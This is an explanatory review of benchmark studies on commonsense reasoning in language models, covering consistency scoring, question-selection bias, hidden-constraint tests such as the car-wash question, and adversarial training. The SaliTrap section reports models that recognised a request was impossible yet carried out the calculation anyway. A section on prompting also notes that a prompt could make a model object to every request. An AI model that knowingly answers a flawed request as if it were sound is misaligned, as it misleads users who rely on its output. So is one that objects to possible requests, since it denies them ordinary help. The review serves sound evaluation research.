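### Right once and right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model always fails on certain questions or sometimes fails on many. *BrainBench* therefore also reports consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every run:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
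|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7 | 24 |

*Per cent.*

Claude Haiku 4.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, so which is better depends on whether an occasional wrong answer matters. Claude Opus 4.6's errors cluster on certain questions. It answered 74% of the questions correctly in all three runs, but would have done so on only 52% if it had the same 80.3% chance of being right on every question in every run.

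Google DeepMind released a test designed around consistency on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one public example, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

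The test has a lenient and a strict way to score a family. The lenient one gives credit if the model succeeds within four attempts. The strict one requires a right answer to all four prompts in all four runs, which is 16 right answers in a row. If a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of passing is

$$0.98^{16}\approx 0.72$$

So a model that gets 98% of answers right would still fail 28% of the families, and one that gets 96% right would fail 48%.

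The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their strict scores were better than independent errors would produce:

| | Families passed on the strict score |
|---|---|
| Prediction for 96% per answer, independent errors | 52 |
| Prediction for 98% per answer, independent errors | 72 |
| Average of the five best models | 85.8 |
| Best model | 92.4 |
| Prediction for 98% per answer, if all errors fall in families the model always gets wrong | 98 |

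*Per cent.*

The results lie between the two extremes because the errors partly cluster. The best model, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, made at least one mistake in about ten of the 136 families. If its errors were independent, it would have needed to answer about 99.5% of the questions correctly to get a strict score of 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues report lenient scores between 98.5% and 100% for 12 of the models, but strict scores between 18.6% and 92.4%. This suggests that even the weaker models can do nearly all the tasks, but not dependably. But lenient scoring can reward luck. Guessing on a two-option question gives a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. A high lenient score is therefore better evidence of ability on a question with many possible answers, such as listing the colours of five letters in order.

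Consistency matters most when a program uses a model's answers without a person checking them. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates add up over a task with many steps. If each step has a 98% chance of success and one error ruins the result, a task with 35 independent steps will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

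*Humanity's First Exam* provides little evidence about everyday knowledge. Only four families, or 16 prompts, test commonsense and physical reasoning, so failing one family would lower a model's score in that category by 25 points. Most of the test involves pictures, and visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. The main kinds Rojas lists are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that miscounts steaming mugs may still know that hot coffee steams. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text, which makes sense if the model misread the picture.

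### Questions chosen because a model failed

The people who wrote these tests were looking for errors. The car-wash question became famous because models got it wrong, and nobody knows how many similar questions people tried but didn't post because models answered them correctly. *BrainBench* took its categories from known failures, including Opper's test. Epoch AI notes that SimpleBench's questions were meant to challenge the models of the time.

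Kelly and colleagues describe their selection in the most detail. They collected widely shared examples of simple errors from social media, identified the abilities involved, and wrote new prompts for each ability. In May and June 2026, they ran every original prompt four times on each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A prompt also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

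Keeping only the questions that a model has failed can greatly inflate its error rate. Suppose a model always answers 9,900 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and gets each of the other 100 wrong half the time. Its true error rate is 0.5%. If researchers run every question four times and keep those with at least one error, they end up with about 94 questions. On this new test, the model has an error rate of 50%, a hundred times the true rate.

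The distortion depends on how much the errors cluster. If the model instead had a 1% chance of error on every question, the researchers would keep about 394 questions, but the model would still get only 1% of them wrong the next time, because the original errors were due to chance and the selected questions are no harder than the rest. Real models fall between these two cases, as the strict scores on *Humanity's First Exam* show. To estimate an error rate in ordinary use from a score on selected questions, one therefore needs to know how many questions the researchers rejected and how much the errors cluster.

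Luck probably played some part in the selection of questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. With 20 answers per prompt, a prompt on which every model has a 2% chance of error would pass the filter about a third of the time. This may be one reason the best models now get 96% to 98% of single tries right on questions people chose for their difficulty. The other likely reason is that these models are better than the five used for the selection. Selection can also make comparisons unfair, since a model used to select the questions is at a disadvantage against one that wasn't.

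Scores on selected questions can still show whether newer models make a certain mistake less often than older ones. But researchers would have to check answers to a random sample of real user questions to learn how often people encounter such mistakes.

A question's fame can distort the results in the opposite direction. Another question that spread online was how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup is upside down, but the assistants insisted it was unusable. Danilevsky told IBM that neither this question nor the car-wash one works any more, because both are on Reddit and "It's been learned". If that is right, a current model's correct answer to either question may come from memory. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private to reduce this problem.

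## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may simply be biased towards driving. Li and colleagues test for this in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the reason for the trip. If you are going to the car wash to buy a gift card, you don't need the car there, so you should walk.

### Scoring questions in pairs

One version of each pair has an unstated requirement, which Li and colleagues call a hidden constraint, and the other version doesn't. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action that satisfies the constraint (here, driving) when the constraint applies. Let $p_R$ be the probability that it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity, $S$, is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two versions:

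$$S=p_A-p_R,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{p_A+(1-p_R)}{2}=\frac{1+S}{2}$$

Four invented models show how this works:

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "walk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Says "drive" only when the trip needs the car | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Usually says "drive" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 75% |

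A model that always says "drive" gets 100% under ordinary scoring, which uses only questions where the constraint applies. Under paired scoring, its selectivity is 0, the same as that of a model that always says "walk".

The model that usually says "drive" also looks better under ordinary scoring, with 90% instead of 75%. The size of the difference follows from the definitions:

$$p_A-\frac{1+S}{2}=\frac{p_R-(1-p_A)}{2}$$

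Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and $1-p_A$ is how often it misses a real one. Ordinary scores are therefore too high for any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

If a model lacked the knowledge that washing a car requires the car, changing the reason for the trip shouldn't affect its answer, and its selectivity $S$ would be close to 0. A clearly positive $S$ therefore means that the model has some relevant knowledge and that this knowledge affects its choice. A low $S$ is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be either missing or unused.

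### How distance competes with the constraint

To see how much the constraint matters, Li and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to buy coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of "drive" from that of "walk", so a positive score favours walking:

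| Model | Score, coffee at 10 m | Score, car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
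| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For GPT-OSS-120B, +0.9 means that "walk" is about 2.5 times as likely as "drive", and −2.1 means that "drive" is about eight times as likely as "walk".

In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, but the scores for the car wash were lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts a model's preference without determining its answer. If it determined the answer, the models would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, but six of them preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

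GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but the car wash lowered its score by only 2.5 on average. It was right because it had little preference for walking in the first place, even for coffee 10 metres away. Qwen3-4B's average shift was four times as large, but its preference for walking was so strong that it still got the answer wrong. (Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, so this contrast is only rough.)

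The shift suggests that the relevant knowledge isn't completely missing. But the questions about the car wash mention a car and those about coffee don't, so the word "car" alone might make "drive" more likely. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of at least 0.80 between the scores for the two trips, but any two scores that fall steadily with distance will be correlated. Even a sensible person might be more certain about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. The wrong answers at short distances are better evidence that the constraint had too little influence.

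Li and colleagues measured the models' preferences without letting them write out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. Models also don't always follow the misleading detail. In another test, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the more expensive shop however large the saving.

### Which constraints models miss

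Li and colleagues then tested 14 models on HOB, a set of 500 questions about many everyday situations. In 142 of them, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting answer. The models answered each question ten times, with these average results:

| Type of constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedural | The shop is closed at that time | 81.7 |
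| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of these answers right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%.

Part of the difficulty with these constraints may come from the misleading details that accompany them. In the questions about presence, the misleading detail is always a short distance or a quick method, never a low price. Average accuracy was lowest on questions with a short distance, at 74.0%, compared with at least 83.3% for the other kinds of detail. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difficulty is specific to presence.

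Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 situations with a strong, medium or weak misleading detail. Accuracy was 70.0% with a strong detail, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. The misleading detail may not explain all of this difference, because some of the weak versions also make the right answer easier to reach for another reason. In one, the car wash is two miles away, so a model could choose "drive" because of the distance alone.

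HOB also includes versions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models scored lower on those. But these versions differ from the original questions by an average of ten words, so it is hard to know what caused the change. The automatic grader that marked the answers was also less reliable on these versions. Two people who checked a sample agreed with it about 87% and 75% of the time.

### Applying constraints that aren't there

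CORE-100 fixes most of these problems. It has 100 situations, each in two versions that differ in length by at most two words. In one situation, the second version replaces a couch with a lamp, so moving it no longer requires a vehicle. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to prefer the same action. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed this and several other checks. Each model then chose between two actions, seven times per version.

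Here are the results for seven of the ten models and for the people who judged the questions:

| | Right with the constraint | Applied the constraint when absent | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.876 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 0.843 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.826 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.816 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.714 | 85.7 |
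| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.610 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.410 | 70.5 |
| People | 96 | 10 | 0.867 | 93.3 |

*All columns except selectivity are in per cent.*

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary scoring would overstate their performance. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint and would rank first under ordinary scoring, but it ranks fourth in balanced accuracy. GPT-5.4 missed real constraints 8% of the time and applied absent ones 31% of the time.

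Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored as more selective than people, but its margin of error (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human score, so the two are effectively tied. The margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human score. That score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same judgements to decide which questions to keep. The best four models were therefore roughly as selective as people, while the weaker ones were clearly worse.

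Applying a constraint that isn't there is often less serious than missing a real one. If you walk to the car wash, you can't wash the car, but if you drive to collect a lamp, you still get the lamp. People, too, applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones.

When models did miss real constraints, the constraint was usually presence. On the 16 presence questions, the ten models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models haven't solved the car-wash problem. That is fair for GPT-5.4, which scored 47% on presence questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%, and Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%. The tests took place in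 July 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

An automatic grader can make the same mistake as the models it grades. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the versions without the constraint. When its instructions included the constraint from the other version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the instructions omitted the constraint, it graded all 480 answers in the test correctly. A study that relies on such a grader could therefore greatly overcount the cases in which models apply absent constraints.

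CORE-100 also tests questions that state the requirement, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the couch's cover. The models that rarely missed constraints gained little. Llama 4 Scout could evidently use the fact once it was in the question. The test can't show whether the model lacked the fact before, but it would be surprising if a model of that size didn't know that couches are heavy.

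### Asking for the knowledge without the task

A more direct approach is to ask a model about the relevant fact after it fails. Wu and colleagues did this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible requests. One request asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and gives the distance, load limit, walking speed and cost per trip. A correct response explains that the sand would run out of the funnel instead of calculating the trips. Other requests involve using amusement-park tokens at a supermarket or studying next week to improve last week's exam result.

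The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases:

| Model | Recognised the problem and declined | Recognised it early but did the task anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 |

*Per cent of requests.*

Nearly all the other responses either never mentioned the problem or noticed it only after starting on the calculations.

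GLM-5.1 went ahead in about 56% of the cases where it recognised the problem, which is a high rate. Wu and colleagues report 86%, but their calculation leaves out the cases where the model recognised the problem and declined.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, which is a very different test. CORE-100 offers two actions, one of which works, whereas in SaliTrap no action works and the model has to turn down a detailed request for a calculation.

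Low scores on SaliTrap are also partly due to how Wu and colleagues made it. Four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, took turns answering draft requests. If the model noticed the trap too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. The final set contains only requests that caused a failure, with up to five versions of the same situation. All 12 models failed on 207 of the requests. No people took the test, so it is unclear how many would also have started calculating.

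Models failed more often on requests with more numbers, in all four types of trap. But Wu and colleagues compared different requests rather than adding numbers to the same one. The requests with more numbers may also have been longer or more complicated, so the numbers aren't necessarily the cause.

The follow-up questions mentioned in the first section covered only cases where a model had recognised the problem early but gone ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues asked four models again in three ways. One added a mild hint that the task might be impossible, and another said outright that the question was a trap. The last left out the task completely and asked only about the fact. These are the shares of responses that became correct:

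| Second question | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hint | 98.8 | 92.9 | 89.6 | 60.1 |
| Told it was a trap | 98.9 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| Fact alone | 96.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 94.1 |

*Per cent.*

Missing knowledge wasn't the main problem in these cases, which isn't very surprising, since the original responses had already mentioned the obstacle. The question about the fact alone was also easy to answer correctly. It asked whether a statement was true, such as that an open funnel can't hold loose sand, so a model that agreed with everything would have done well.

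*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, has three levels of questions that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. When the researchers supplied that knowledge, seven of eight models scored at least 83.3% at the middle level, but scores at the hardest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. The remaining errors can't come from missing knowledge, because the models had been given it. Adding a statement about how to apply the knowledge raised scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points, though such a statement may nearly give away the answer.

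Other studies infer unused knowledge less directly. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested ambiguous Turkish sentences. An English equivalent would be "the assistant of the surgeon who was holding the scalpel", where either person could be holding it but most readers will think of the surgeon. People consistently used their knowledge of such events to choose a reading, while the models did so much less reliably. The paper suggests that the models have this knowledge but apply it inconsistently. However, the difference may come partly from the tasks, because people answered questions about the sentences while the models only had to prefer one continuation over another.

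Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside a model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a hidden constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then recorded the internal activity produced by a version of the question that stated the constraint, and copied it into the model while it processed the original question. This moved Qwen3-14B's preference strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

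Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that in such failures the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. They may be right, but the questions their classifier had to distinguish also differed in wording, so it may have detected the wording instead of the constraint. Testing it on situations it hadn't seen in training makes this less likely. The study covered only two models, and their results differed too much to show how common either pattern is.

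### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research also found a large gap between the Wikipedia facts that models store and those they can recall. Even with extended reasoning, the leading models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

Part of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model usually got it right in at least one of two tasks that supplied the original text leading up to it. It counted as recalled only if the model usually got each of four ordinary questions right. If the model had an independent 90% chance of meeting that standard on each question, it would meet it on all four only 66% of the time.

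But the strict definition doesn't explain why models recall well-known facts better than obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Without extended reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Extended reasoning helped models much more with facts they had stored than with facts they hadn't, which suggests that it helps them retrieve knowledge they already have.

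The facts in the study are encyclopedic, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Nearly all everyday facts are more familiar than an obscure Wikipedia page, which should make them easier to recall, but people seldom write them down. The study makes it plausible that a model could know that a car wash needs a car and still fail to recall it, but doesn't show that this happens.

### Why prompts help in some studies but not in others

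If models have the knowledge but don't use it, a better prompt might be enough to fix the problem. For *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the independent researcher Heejin Jo tried this with the car-wash question and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most effective single addition was a template that made the model describe the situation and the task before recommending an action. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the same template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6:

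| Model | Prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Goal-first template | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Goal-first template | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside a long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside a long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

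Sonnet 4.5 failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials even though the facts it was given included that the car was parked in the driveway. When the model was given only the question and answered wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The follow-up is a strong hint, but the model probably couldn't have used it without knowing that a car wash needs a car.

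With the template, the model wrote in all 17 successful trials that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three failed trials, it wrote that the task was to get the person there. This supports Jo's explanation that stating the goal brings out the hidden constraint, although the model may have already been leaning towards an answer when it described the task.

The long prompt came from an interview-coaching app and had more than 60 lines, including instructions to begin with specifics and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words long. Jo argues that the prompt made the model give its answer before working through the template. In a separate manual test, the model first wrote "Short answer: Walk", then wrote that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

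That example doesn't fit the main results very well. In the 20 trials with the first profile, Jo's automatic check found no response that mentioned the constraint. If the reasoning had simply come too late, some responses should have mentioned it. The word limit may have left the model too little room to reason, but Jo didn't test this separately.

Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 with the question alone either, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the template. Both studies used only the version of the question where driving is the right answer, so a template that made the model say "drive" every time would have got the same score.

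Wu and colleagues say that a simple prompt substantially closes the gap on SaliTrap. Their best prompt told the model to check first whether the task was physically possible and, if it wasn't, to say so and stop. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, though both models still failed to avoid many of the traps.

Li and colleagues found much less benefit on CORE-100. They tested three prompts on four models, telling each model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. The only statistically reliable improvement came from breaking the goal into steps, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Selectivity fell slightly in six of the twelve combinations of prompt and model. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 apply absent constraints 5 points more often, while its accuracy on real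 ones hardly changed.

Both results can be correct because the models started with very different problems. On CORE-100, the four models already chose the right action 87% to 100% of the time when the constraint applied, so a reminder to look for constraints could improve little. Their more common mistake was applying constraints that weren't there, which a reminder could easily make worse. On SaliTrap, the two models missed or ignored the obstacle in most cases, so a reminder could help much more.

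The prompts also gave different instructions. On SaliTrap, models often noticed the problem but did the calculation anyway, and the best prompt told them to stop. None of the three CORE-100 prompts addressed that kind of compliance, and its two-option questions rarely called for it.

Paired scoring explains only some of the disagreement. On HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of questions it got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. The model improved on questions both with and without the constraint, so it wasn't just choosing the cautious answer more often. HOB's loosely matched questions, open-ended answers and automatic grading may also have contributed to the difference from CORE-100.

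Li, Krishnan and Padman reported that similar prompts made ten models apply absent constraints far more often. The changes were much smaller on CORE-100, which is the better test because its pairs are closely matched and human-checked.

Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would look like a complete success. Wu and colleagues could check for this by adding a possible version of the sand question, in which the worker uses a bucket. If GLM-5.1 still refused to calculate the number of trips, part of its 31-point improvement would come from objecting more often rather than from noticing what is impossible.

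## Whether training on adversarial examples closes the gap

A better prompt helps only in the conversation that contains it, while training could fix the problem for everyone. The obvious training material is adversarial examples, which are questions that someone wrote, altered or selected because models get them wrong. Studies since 2019 have found that training on them usually improves scores on other questions from the same source, but helps much less on questions from elsewhere and sometimes lowers those scores.

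### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used a small amount of this training to find out why a test is hard. They took a model that did well on an ordinary test and badly on a "challenge" test, fine-tuned it further on a few challenge examples, sometimes only 100, and measured both scores again.

Suppose a model starts at 90% on the ordinary test and 50% on the challenge test, a gap of 40 points. These are three possible results, with invented scores:

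| Result | Ordinary test | Challenge test | Share of gap closed | What Liu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 89 | 86 | 90% | The original training data lacked variety |
| The gap stays | 90 | 52 | 5% | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix |
| The gap closes, but the ordinary score falls | 74 | 86 | 90% | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains artifacts |

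If $o$ is the ordinary score before the extra training, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the challenge scores before and after it, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{h_1-h_0}{o-h_0}$$

Liu and colleagues found all three results across six challenge sets. Most tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. Adding the empty phrase "and false is not true" misled ESIM, a network older than BERT, because it had learned to treat words like "not" as signs of a contradiction. Training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap, and ESIM still did well on the ordinary test. Spelling errors remained a problem after training, even for a version of ESIM that could process individual letters.

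On a set about numbers, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ESIM's score on ordinary examples fell substantially. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few sentences, and it probably learned a shortcut instead, since 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" and 95% of those had the same answer. A program with three simple rules scored over 80%.

RoBERTa showed a similar trade-off on questions about tables. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples raised its scores on altered questions but lowered its scores on the original tests.

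By this scheme, ELECTRA's small gain on the synonym questions in QADS points to a weakness in the model, since the training closed only 2% to 6% of the gap. But Lin and colleagues' published results table has no SQuAD 2.0 scores from after that training, so we can't rule out that the training lowered the model's ordinary score. The scheme also assumes that the answer key is correct. If the questions and answers were mismatched, which would fit the QADS figures, training could close as little of the gap as it would if the model had a real weakness.

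### Three meanings of "closing the gap"

A developer could collect 1,000 questions like the one about the car wash and train a model on 800 of them. The model may then do better on the other 200, which the same people wrote in the same way. It may also do better on trick questions that other people wrote, and it may give fewer bad answers to people asking about their own errands.

Training on adversarial examples could improve a model's answers to new questions from the same source, to questions from other sources, or to questions that come up in everyday use. All three could count as closing the gap, but only the last would matter much to users. The studies below provide plenty of evidence about questions from the same source, some about questions from other sources, and almost none about everyday use.

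### New questions from the same source

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) collected questions in the style of SWAG, each with four possible endings. The writers were mostly computer science students, who could see how a version of BERT answered. They earned extra course credit for each valid question that fooled the model, and the same amount again if it still fooled the model after fine-tuning on other submissions. The second reward discouraged them from reusing a trick that a model could easily learn. Chen and colleagues kept 2,801 questions, including some that hadn't fooled the model.

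| Training of BERT-large | Accuracy on CODAH |
|---|---|
| SWAG only | 41.3 |
| SWAG, then about 560 CODAH questions | 63.2 |
| SWAG, then about 2,240 CODAH questions | 69.5 |
| About 2,240 CODAH questions, without SWAG | 67.5 |
| The same, but with only the answers visible | 52.2 |
| People | 95.3 |

*Per cent. Random guessing would score 25.*

Training on the full set of questions closed about half of the gap between BERT and people. Most of that gain came from the first 560 questions, and training on four times as many added only 6 more points.

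Some of the gain probably has little to do with common sense. A model trained and tested without the questions scored 52.2%, 11 points more than the SWAG-trained model scored with them. Chen and colleagues point out that common sense can rule out some answers without the question, such as one in which a man picks up his phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone. But a model that already had this kind of common sense should have been able to use it before the extra training. The extra training may instead have taught the model what right answers in CODAH tend to look like.

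In *RICA*, Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether training carries over to more varied wording. Their statements use invented words to keep models from answering by recalling facts. For example, a model must decide whether a prindag that is lighter than a fluberg should float more or less than the fluberg. Before training, all five models scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

After fine-tuning on up to 8,000 statements that a program had generated and people had checked, the best models reached almost 90% accuracy on other generated statements. But every model stayed near 50% on 1,600 statements that people had reworded, and RoBERTa-large didn't improve on these even with 80,000 training examples. People scored 91.7% on a sample from both sets.

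Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the program's sentence patterns rather than common sense. But the models could also have scored 50% if they knew the facts and ignored changes in wording. The hand-written set words each underlying fact in 24 ways, and by my count of the listed operations, half of these reverse the correct answer, for instance by replacing "fit into" with "contain". A model that ignored the changes would give the same answer all 24 times and get 12 right. The scores are therefore good evidence that the training didn't teach models to cope with rewording, but weaker evidence that they lacked the facts.

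### Questions that people wrote to beat a model

In reading comprehension, researchers collected adversarial questions on a larger scale. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, showed workers a Wikipedia passage and had them write questions until a model got one wrong. They ran this separately against BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions each time. Here is how RoBERTa did after different kinds of training:

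| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.0 |
| About 87,600 ordinary | 86.3 | 64.3 | 26.7 |
| About 87,600 ordinary and 10,000 that beat RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 45.9 |
| People | not given | 78.5 | 73.7 |

*F1 scores.*

Training RoBERTa only on adversarial questions lowered its score on ordinary ones by more than 10 points. Training it on a mix of both avoided that loss and still closed about 40% of the gap between the model and people on the hardest set. A drop in the ordinary score after inoculation may therefore come from training only on hard examples rather than from a deep conflict between the datasets.

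Bartolo and colleagues also found that some of the questions' difficulty was specific to the copy of RoBERTa that workers had been trying to beat. That copy scored 5.9 on the questions that beat it, while other copies, trained on the same data from different random starting points, averaged 26.7. Retraining on the same data thus gained about 21 points, more than the 19 that training on the adversarial questions then added. A study that uses the original copy as its baseline will greatly overstate the benefit of its training data.

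Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the best-controlled comparison. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions, all about the same pool of passages. They built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage. Because of the random assignment, differences between the sets must come from how workers wrote the questions or from chance.

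These are some results for RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind:

| Test | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool BERT | Only those that did fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues' questions that beat RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

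*Exact match, in per cent.*

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests, including DROP, which was also built using a model to reject easy questions, but mostly worsened them on the rest of the 12 outside tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions instead.

Training on questions that had fooled BERT usually worked less well than training on a random selection of all the questions written to fool it. One likely reason is that the questions that fool a model cover a narrower range. In the BERT group, workers wrote fewer questions about people and dates, which BERT probably answered well, and more that required reasoning about numbers. Training on such a collection gives a model fewer examples of the questions people ordinarily ask.

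This study collected questions in a single round, so workers kept attacking the same weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and retrained the model after each one. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One comparison group worked with a model that never changed, and the other worked without a model.

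For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the changing opponent was ahead, scoring 84.4% on an expert-written test. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

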